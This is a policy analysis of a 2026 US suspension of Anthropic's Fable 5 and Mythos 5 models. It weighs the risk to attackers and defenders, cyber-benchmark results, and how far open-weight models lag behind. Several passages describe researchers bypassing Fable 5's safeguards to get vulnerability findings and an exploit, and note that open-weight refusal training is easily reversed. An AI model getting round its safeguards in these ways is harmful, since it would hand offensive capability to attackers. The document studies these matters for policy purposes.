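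Anthropic made this kind of defence. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, it rested partly on a demonstration in which the bypass revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities. But an assessment should compare the most an attacker could get through the bypass with the most the same attacker could get elsewhere. A demonstration on easy flaws shows only the minimum the bypass could yield.

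In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos, who organised the open letter, said that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write individual demonstration exploits. He said they did not claim to have made it search a huge code base for hours and then chain the flaws into a complete attack, which Mythos does especially well. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team stopped after two days and may not have found everything its technique could do.

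Even an equally capable rival is not always a full substitute. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined AI companies' policies of relaxing safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. They list three conditions under which this would leave the risk of misuse unchanged, and the same conditions determine whether a withdrawal is futile:

- Attackers know about the other model.
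- They can switch to it with little friction.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

The authors consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold, but in June the first two probably held for competent attackers. The open letter named several alternatives, and customers could still use Opus 4.8 through the same company's service. Doubt about the third is a better argument for the order. An attacker might use a jailbroken Fable 5 for one difficult step and an open-weight model for everything else, and losing Fable 5 could then stop the whole attack.

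The incremental standard also has a weakness that grows with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines, a world without modern AI and a world that already contains the riskiest models on the market. Under the second, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if five successive models each allow 4% more attacks than the one before, attacks rise by about 22%, even though no single increase looks alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparison with existing models could let the overall risk grow exponentially, and objects particularly to open-weight developers using their own previous release as the baseline.

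Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully claim that precautions at that mine alone would have changed nothing. Likewise, if five models give criminals the same help, withdrawing one reduces the risk very little, but withdrawing all five might reduce it a great deal. The incremental standard can therefore clear every model in a market that is too dangerous as a whole. This is a good argument for rules that cover all comparable models, but a weaker one for an order against a single company, especially when some of the alternatives are open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

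### The capability standard

A capability standard avoids that drift because the threshold stays the same when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. It is also easier for officials to apply. Judging incremental risk requires current knowledge of what every serious model in the world can do, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have it. He therefore expects the capability standard to prevail, whether or not it is the better test.

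Much depends on which ability triggers a restriction. For the reason the open letter gave, a rule against models that can find flaws would restrict every good coding model. Stamos proposes a higher threshold, the ability to build complete, working exploit chains, because finding flaws has become cheap. By his description, Mythos 5 meets that threshold, but Amazon had not shown that Fable 5 did under the bypass. Because his rule is based only on ability and not on who the users are, it would have restricted Mythos 5, which only vetted defenders could use, but not Fable 5, which was on general sale.

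Hoefer's best argument for the capability standard is that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". A government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may get it too late to act.

### What a government can still take back

Whether waiting to suspend a model is dangerous depends on what spreads in the meantime. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* observes that nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. A hosted model also has a bottleneck, because it runs on the provider's computers. Anthropic closed access to Fable 5 within hours and later reopened it. Officials can therefore wait a week for better evidence about a hosted model and still cut off access afterwards.

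The argument that release can't be undone applies fully to open-weight models, and it favours deciding whether to restrict them before their weights are published. Leicht and Phillips-Robins make the same point about exports of advanced chips.

Some of what a hosted model produces is just as permanent. An attacker who wrote an exploit with Fable 5 on 11 June still had it on 13 June, and could use it until the software's maker fixed the flaw and users installed the fix. A rival laboratory that had trained its own model on Fable 5's answers kept whatever that model had learned. A suspension stops attackers and rivals from getting more output from the model, but doesn't recover what they already have. The harm from waiting therefore depends on how fast attackers are producing exploits and rivals are collecting answers. Spending a few days on a proper comparison does little harm if both are slow,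 but could do a lot if a universal jailbreak is circulating.

The officials' argument that a suspension is reversible needs a similar qualification. Commerce could restore defenders' access, but it could not undo an intrusion on 20 June through a flaw that a defender with access would have repaired on 18 June.

### A formula for the net effect

A simple formula puts the attackers' loss and the defenders' loss on the same scale:

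net attacks averted = T × [(a_M − a_S) − h × (d_M − d_S)]

The first bracketed difference is the number of attacks per week that attackers can no longer carry out. The second is the number of repairs per week that defenders can no longer make, and h converts those repairs into attacks. A positive result means the order reduced the number of successful attacks. All the values below are invented except T, which matches the length of the June controls.

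| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Weeks of suspension | 2.57 (18 days) |
| a_M | Successful attacks per week if attackers have the model | 100 |
| a_S | The same if they have only the best substitute | 95 |
| d_M | Flaws repaired per week if defenders have the model | 400 |
| d_S | The same if they have only the best substitute | 250 |
| h | Attacks prevented by each extra repair | 0.02 or 0.05 |

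With these numbers, the suspension prevents 5 attacks a week but also stops defenders from making 150 repairs a week. If one repair in fifty prevents an attack (h = 0.02), the missing repairs let through 3 attacks a week, so the order prevents a net 2 attacks a week, or about 5 over 18 days. If one repair in twenty prevents an attack (h = 0.05), the missing repairs let through 7.5 attacks a week, and the order adds about 6 attacks over the same period. The order stops reducing attacks and starts adding them when h exceeds 5 ÷ 150, or about 0.033. Two observers who agree on everything about the models could still disagree about the order because their estimates of h differ slightly.

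An order is clearly right when the model gives attackers much more than they can get elsewhere. If attackers with the model carry out 150 attacks a week and everything else stays the same, the order removes 55 a week. It averts about 134 attacks at the lower value of h and about 122 at the higher one. For such an order to be harmful, more than one repair in three would have to prevent an attack. That seems implausible, since many of the flaws that models find are of little use to an attacker. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on the economics of software flaws, warns against treating a report of a possible flaw as equivalent to a working exploit chain.

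If the weekly rates stay constant, the length of the suspension affects the size of the result but not its sign. The rates probably change, however. Stamos told Hendrix on 16 June, four days into the suspension, that a Chinese laboratory had just released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model close to Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks. Nobody had yet tested its security abilities. Each such release can raise a_S, so the benefit of keeping one model off the market tends to shrink with time. A release can also raise d_S if defenders are willing to use the new model.

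The formula also helps assess Korman's complaint that the open letter contradicted itself. If rival models are nearly as good, both brackets should be small. Setting d_S at 380 instead of 250, for instance, raises the break-even value of h from 0.033 to 0.25, which makes the order look better. The signatories' argument requires attackers to switch models easily and defenders to switch slowly. That is possible, for the reason Capdevielle gave, but it depends on organisations and their approval procedures, so tests of the models cannot establish it.

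The formula gives a clearer answer for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Unless someone had leaked access to Mythos 5, the first bracket was close to zero, so suspending that model probably raised the risk. For Fable 5, whether the suspension raised or lowered the risk depends mainly on how much the bypass let users do.

Nobody has published measured values for these quantities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* shows how researchers might begin to estimate the attackers' side. The 2025 paper divides attacks into scenarios by type of attacker, target and method, such as ransomware against small businesses. For each scenario, it estimates the risk without AI and the risk when every attacker makes full use of AI. To estimate the effect of a suspension, researchers would have to start with attackers who already use the best remaining model, because a comparison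 with no AI at all would greatly overstate the risk that an order removes.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not specify the period over which attacks are counted. Including attacks that come months after a missed repair raises h and weakens the case for the order. But defenders may catch up once they regain access, in which case the suspension only delays their repairs. If a repair would prevent 0.05 attacks, spread evenly over a year, delaying it by 18 days allows only about 0.0025 more attacks. Attackers can catch up too, and an extortion gang that loses its tool in June may strike in July instead. If both sides fully make up the lost time, the order has little effect on the risk of attack.

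Stamos left open whether the world's software contains a finite number of flaws that defenders are gradually eliminating, or whether each better model will find flaws that earlier ones missed. The answer affects how far defenders can catch up. If the number is finite, a short interruption delays work that defenders will eventually finish. If each better model reveals more flaws, defenders will always have new ones to fix, and time lost after each release matters more.

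A count of attacks also gives little weight to rare disasters. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that if attackers got advanced AI tools before defenders, their attacks could match or exceed NotPetya and WannaCry, malware outbreaks that caused billions of dollars in damage. If leaving a model on sale added, each week, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack as harmful as 10,000 ordinary ones, that would average out to 10 extra ordinary attacks a week. This is twice the attackers' loss in the first example, and it would make the order worthwhile even at h = 0.05. Officials who fear such an event can reasonably act on a small probability. But an unrepaired flaw might equally be the one that enables a disaster, so the estimate of defenders' losses should include the same allowance.

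The two sides also compete to find the same flaws, which the formula treats as separate streams. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a race in which attacker and defender each discover a given flaw at a random time, with a constant average rate. The attacker's chance of finding it first is the attacker's rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the defender finds flaws four times as fast as the attacker, that chance is 20%. Halving both rates leaves it at 20% and only makes the race longer. If a suspension halves the defender's rate and slows the attacker by a tenth, the attacker's chance rises to about 31%.

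Displacement can also make attackers harder to detect. In *authorized speed*, the blogger instantial relays Joshua Saxe's argument that attackers who use a hosted model risk exposure because the provider keeps logs, and that running an open-weight model privately removes this risk. An attacker who switches from Fable 5 to such a model may carry out as many attacks as before, but Anthropic's staff can no longer see the requests. However, logs don't prevent an attack if reviewers miss the misuse or find it only afterward.

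### When a delay gives defenders a head start

Supporters of a suspension can argue that it buys time even if rivals will soon catch up. This applies Helen Toner's broader argument for what she calls adaptation buffers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines them as the periods between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability, during which society can build resilience. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using these periods is more realistic than trying to keep a capability out of the wrong hands for good. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that limits on access block beneficial uses and become less feasible as smaller groups learn to train strong models, so society needs other defences by the time those limits fail.

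Project Glasswing gave some defenders a buffer of this kind. From April, software makers such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks could search their own products with Mythos while the public could not. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that such defenders might have needed only a few weeks' lead. Biological defences, such as vaccines and stockpiles, would take far longer. The estimate of a few weeks is most plausible for companies that control their own code and can send out repairs quickly. A hospital that runs other companies' software has to wait for the repair and then install it, often with few staff.

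*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) predicts that well-resourced attackers will benefit early, while even well-resourced defenders will need more time and poorer ones will struggle to use frontier AI at all. It suggests priority access for defenders as one remedy. *Asymmetry by Design* also finds that defenders often adopt new tools later than attackers, and lists overregulation as one cause. Both papers give a reason to delay general release, but a delay helps only if defenders have the tools or staff to use the extra time.

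The June order took the model away from both attackers and defenders for its first two weeks. Defenders with a backlog of repairs could still have used that time. When a company has more confirmed flaws than its engineers can repair, losing the model that finds them prevents few repairs, and a pause in new discoveries may help. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* emphasizes this bottleneck, the cost of checking findings and preparing repairs. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes the opposite one. In its numerical example, AI speeds up patching so much that finding flaws becomes the limiting step, and the number of exploits then grows without limit. A suspension harms defenders more in that case because it removes a tool they need to find flaws.

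If defenders can keep the model, the repair gap in the first example falls to zero, and the order averts about 13 attacks in 18 days whatever the value of h. If the approved defenders account for only 80% of the extra repairs, the rest of the profession still makes 30 fewer repairs a week, and the order reduces attacks overall as long as fewer than one in six of those lost repairs would have prevented an attack. An exemption can fail if an approved organisation leaks the model, which officials feared SK Telecom might do. Commerce moved towards letting defenders keep access with its exemption of 26 June. For a few days, some defenders had Mythos 5 again while the public had neither model.

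## Whether rival and open-weight models could do the same

The June order deprived attackers only of capabilities they could not get from the models that stayed available. The published evidence suggests that they lost almost no ability to produce the results that alarmed officials. The loss could have been large for harder tasks, because the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was well ahead of any model people could download at the time.

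### What Anthropic's comparison covered

Anthropic had designed Fable 5's safeguards to block certain findings about software vulnerabilities, but Amazon's researchers obtained some from the model. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. During the suspension, Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws and reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. It also reports that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration: those three, GPT-5.4, and four older or smaller Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7).

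Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 are the most informative models on the list. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic had released eight months earlier, so the demonstration can't have required much ability. Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, so attackers may already have had copies on their own machines, which no order to an American company could remove.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself, with two of its products at stake, and published the conclusion without the prompts, the outputs or the number of attempts each model needed. Amazon's report remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Anthropic says that "every model we tested" could reproduce the exploit, but only that "many" could identify the flaws, so some of the eight may have missed a few.

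No outside laboratory appears to have published a replication. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* describes the abilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge, but the only test results it cites are Anthropic's. Katie Moussouris, who had read the report, reached a similar view without running a comparison. CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards, which does not show whether rival models could produce the same answers.

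The government did not dispute the comparison, which is slight evidence in Anthropic's favour because Commerce had access to the models and could have contradicted it. But the comparison appeared on the day Commerce lifted the controls, when the two sides had already settled and had little reason to reopen the argument.

Even if the comparison is entirely accurate, it shows little about the limits of Fable 5's ability, because a test that every model passes cannot show which model is most capable. Anthropic's result rebuts the claim that Amazon had exposed something unique, but it does not show how much more the same method could yield.

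### Where the underlying model was ahead

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that no other model is as good as Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws, and that only the best human specialists can match it. It also wrote that Fable 5 offers no unique offensive abilities. Both products run on the same model, so both statements can be true only while the safeguards hold. A universal jailbreak would unlock abilities that, by Anthropic's account, no other model matches.

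*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, appeared the day before the order. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, into a single index. Most of them measure how well a model writes exploits. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic gave its partners in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, and some of the scores came from the companies' own reports, but the index is better evidence than either company's claims alone.

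The review also explains why some observers thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them. Harder benchmarks released later revealed it. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, whereas partners received a much stronger version.

The review includes Anthropic's launch figures for CyScenarioBench, a benchmark built by the security company Irregular in which a model must complete whole multi-stage attacks. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Opus 4.8, the model that Anthropic's customers had to fall back on, therefore succeeded less than half as often as the suspended Mythos 5.

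Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. Companies that used it reported a far larger number of serious vulnerabilities than before, but Project Glasswing also gave them up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large code base.

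Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, was a harder test. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on the code before trying Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier scanners. Those scanners may have been nearly as good, or there may have been few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in this area probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

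This division helps to reconcile the two sides' positions in June. The open letter's signatories had good reason to say that other models could find flaws, and finding flaws was most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. Officials who feared working exploits and complete attacks were concerned with abilities in which the underlying model was ahead of the others.

### A simulated attack on a company network

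UK AISI tests whether a model can carry out a complete attack by placing it in a cyber range, a simulated network of machines and services with flaws. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack starts with the intruder already inside the network and has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the result a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to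 one model family.

Ten attempts on this test are too few to show which model is more capable. If the two were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap of at least three successes about a quarter of the time. Results on a second range are some evidence that Mythos was ahead. According to Epoch AI, the April version completed UK AISI's "Cooling Tower" range in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model had completed it.

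For the June order, GPT-5.5's result matters more than the exact ranking because this rival model had completed the same 32-step attack and stayed on sale while Anthropic's models were unavailable. Without Fable 5, an attacker able to use all of GPT-5.5's abilities would have lost some reliability but could still have attempted a similar attack.

Attackers may not be able to use all those abilities, because testers generally switch off a hosted model's safeguards to measure what it can do, while the public gets the version with the safeguards on. A fair comparison for June would measure what the same attacker could do in the same amount of time with a jailbroken Fable 5, a jailbroken GPT-5.5 and the best open-weight model. Nobody has published such a comparison. The range results show what each company's model could do in principle, and they may overstate how good a substitute GPT-5.5 was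 for a criminal who could not get past its safeguards.

### How far open-weight models trailed

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes for an attacker to use without restriction. On 4 June, eight days before the order, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported an estimate by Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, that such models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems.

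UK AISI published its measurements in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave 70 short cyber tasks to two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The easiest tasks suited people with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest eight required an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. AISI then looked for a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two release dates.

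GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both open-weight models lagged further behind on "The Last Ones", a range where an attacker has to carry out a plan over many steps. On that range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model, so DeepSeek's lag there was longer than the four to seven months in UK AISI's summary.

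UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. Either way, the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months UK AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

These models are also cheap. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A low price partly makes up for lower ability if an attacker can try more often, though more attempts don't help with a step the model cannot do.

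Epoch AI used a different method and estimated that open-weight models lag by four months in general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on their general index and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They averaged the gaps between the two dates. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

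Under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag would have been six months. The researchers say even their method may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

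Estimates of the lag on cyber tasks alone are mostly longer than four months. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research that rated models by the length of the security tasks they could do, measured in the time a human would need. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months. The length of task that the best models could manage had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best models could. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's cyber index to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2 and by then the strongest open-weight model. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on defending networks, used a figure of four to six months in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

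| Estimate | Published (2026) | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | April | Length of security tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| UK AISI | July | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| UK AISI | July | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, longer for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
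| Barry | October | Combined cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| NCSC | December | Estimate based on UK AISI's reporting | 4 to 6 months |

All these figures show which older closed model an open-weight model has caught up with, which is a poor guide to when it will catch up with the newest one. GLM-5.2 matched models from November and February, which predate the jump that UK AISI saw with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. UK AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

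Alex Stamos left open the question of GLM-5.2's security abilities in mid-June, when nobody had tested them. CAISI has since assessed the model and found that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it was weaker than Opus 4.8 and significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The open letter was therefore right that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, but a model a few months behind can stall a third of the way through an attack that a newer one completes.

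### Eighteen days against four to seven months

The suspension lasted eighteen days, or 8% to 15% of the four to seven months by which open-weight models lag. That was too short for open-weight developers to close the gap, so attackers who relied on downloaded models had nothing equal to Mythos 5 at any point during the suspension. This gives the order some support. If someone had been about to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, the order would have denied them a capability they could not get from a downloaded model.

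If a universal jailbreak had appeared at launch and an equally capable open-weight model had followed four to seven months later, the suspension would have covered only about a tenth of the period in which attackers depended on Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards would have had to provide the protection for the rest of that period. To cover all of it, the suspension would have had to last until some time between October 2026 and January 2027.

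Defenders also need that lag. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, the kind of period Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Open-weight developers kept working during the suspension, so defenders lost preparation time each day they went without the suspended models, and Glasswing partners lost the most.

A suspension might lengthen rivals' lag if they were training their models on the suspended model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. If this unproven accusation is true, the order roughly halved the time Moonshot had to collect answers, since Fable 5 was off sale for about half of the 37 days between its launch and Kimi K3's release.

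However, the order may have added little to the cybersecurity protection the safeguards already provided. Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyber tasks than its general results would suggest, and The Decoder offers distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so a rival that collected Claude's answers would get many examples of programming but very few of exploit development. This explanation is speculative but fits the results. If it is correct, a provider can keep selling a model and still make its most dangerous abilities hard to copy.

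### Results from July to December

Kimi K3 gave testers their first chance after the suspension to see whether open-weight models had caught up. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights in late July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs into working exploits. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches on each vulnerability. At the highest stage, the exploit lets an attacker run any program they choose.

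| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities taken to the highest stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The table shows a wide gap in ability, but it overstates what an ordinary user could have got from the American products, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work.

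Kimi K3 also completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the best closed models. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. If one in ten is its true success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the test range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while failed attempts on a real network might alert somebody.

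Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of the company's test suites. On a harder set called FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solution. Two groups of testers using different tasks agree that, a month after the order, the best open-weight model could carry out some attacks but failed at the hardest work.

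The next Chinese release, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that it ranked behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, among the models its developer, Z.ai, tested on ExploitBench. Z.ai chose the models and ran the comparison, so this result has the same weakness as Anthropic's. Barry independently estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That lag goes back to January or February, before Mythos Preview, if counted from GLM-5.3's August debut, or to roughly when Mythos Preview appeared if counted from October.

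By late October there was more direct evidence that an open-weight model could write serious exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The published fixes revealed where the flaws were, so the model did not have to find them. The result still appears to be an advance on three months earlier, when Kimi K3 reached the highest stage on none of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities, although the two tests used different browsers and methods.

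Meanwhile the best closed models had moved further ahead. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on a much harder range, a simulated research company with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

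Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists UK AISI's many caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections. No security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. UK AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

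The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors weakens the general claim that withdrawing one model is pointless. In June, critics could name several models that produced the same results as Fable 5 had for Amazon. On the December range, however, GPT-5.6 Sol was no substitute for its successors, though it came from the same company and was only slightly older. UK AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on that range, so a rival may have been as good. If none was, suspending a jailbroken GPT-6.2 Astra would have deprived attackers of far more capability than the June order did.

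Such a lead would still be temporary. Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A government that suspends a model based on a comparison with its rivals would have to repeat the comparison every few months to know whether the suspension still achieves anything.

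### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut it off the way Anthropic shut off Fable 5. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them, send them abroad or run them on a computer with no internet connection. The model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot tell who is using it or where. If a government ordered the developer to delete the original, every other copy would still work.

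Once a model's weights are published, the developer can also no longer filter requests or ban abusive users, as UK AISI notes. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. UK AISI tested open-weight models in July and found that safeguards barely hindered them.

An order could still have some effect on open-weight models. Many people use them through hosting companies because the biggest models need expensive hardware. A government could forbid firms within its jurisdiction to host a particular model or offer it for download. This would inconvenience casual users and many legitimate businesses, but it would do much less to stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group, which can run its own copy or pay a host in another country.

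A developer has full control over an open-weight model only before publishing its weights. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and chose temporary restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models. A delay gives defenders time, but the developer must be willing to impose it, and the US government has little direct power over a company in China. As of August, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models did not appear to cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

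The main American order against a Chinese open-weight developer in 2026 had a different purpose. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that in late July, the Department of Homeland Security barred federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and told them to remove those products from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products that contain DeepSeek's models. The department was concerned that DeepSeek could collect sensitive data, that Chinese law would let the Chinese government obtain it, and that the software might be insecure.

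It therefore protects agencies only from the risks of using the product themselves. It does not apply to the Defense Department, which has its own restrictions, or to private companies and individuals. Anyone outside the covered agencies, including a criminal planning to attack them, can still download and run DeepSeek's models. The June order, by contrast, aimed to protect everyone from people who might misuse a model.

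## What defenders, attackers and customers did with and without the models

Laboratory tests measure what a model can do, but the effect of the June order also depended on how much defenders and attackers were using such models and how they coped after Anthropic switched two of them off. Defenders have published a good deal about their work with Mythos Preview, while most of what outsiders know about attackers comes from the companies whose models they misused.

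### Firefox and Cloudflare

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gave the fullest account. Its post *The zero-days are numbered* reports that work with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, and that an early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. A later post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

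Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity if ordinary use of the browser, such as visiting a page, can trigger it, but an attacker can't necessarily use such a flaw to take over the computer. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker usually has to chain several flaws together to escape it. Mozilla's engineers generally don't build exploits to test whether flaws are usable, so nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws an attacker could have used.

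The jump from 22 to 271 also overstates the difference between the two models. Mozilla attributes the increase to both better models and much better techniques for directing them. Its engineers developed a harness with Opus 4.6, so it was ready when Mythos Preview arrived. The harness is a program that gives the model one part of the code at a time, lets the model run test cases and discards any suspected flaw that can't be reproduced. Mozilla says swapping in a different model is "trivial" once the whole system is in place.

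Mozilla's figures for April 2026 give a rough estimate of how many security bugs it would have fixed without Mythos Preview. It shipped fixes for 423 that month, compared with 20 to 30 in each month of 2025. Mythos Preview found about 308 of them, counting the 271 and roughly a third of another 111 that Mozilla found internally. The remaining 115 or so came from outside researchers, other models and older methods such as fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Without Mythos Preview, Mozilla might have fixed only those 115, or somewhat more if another model had found some of the other 308. Even 115 would have been nearly four times as many as in its busiest month of 2025.

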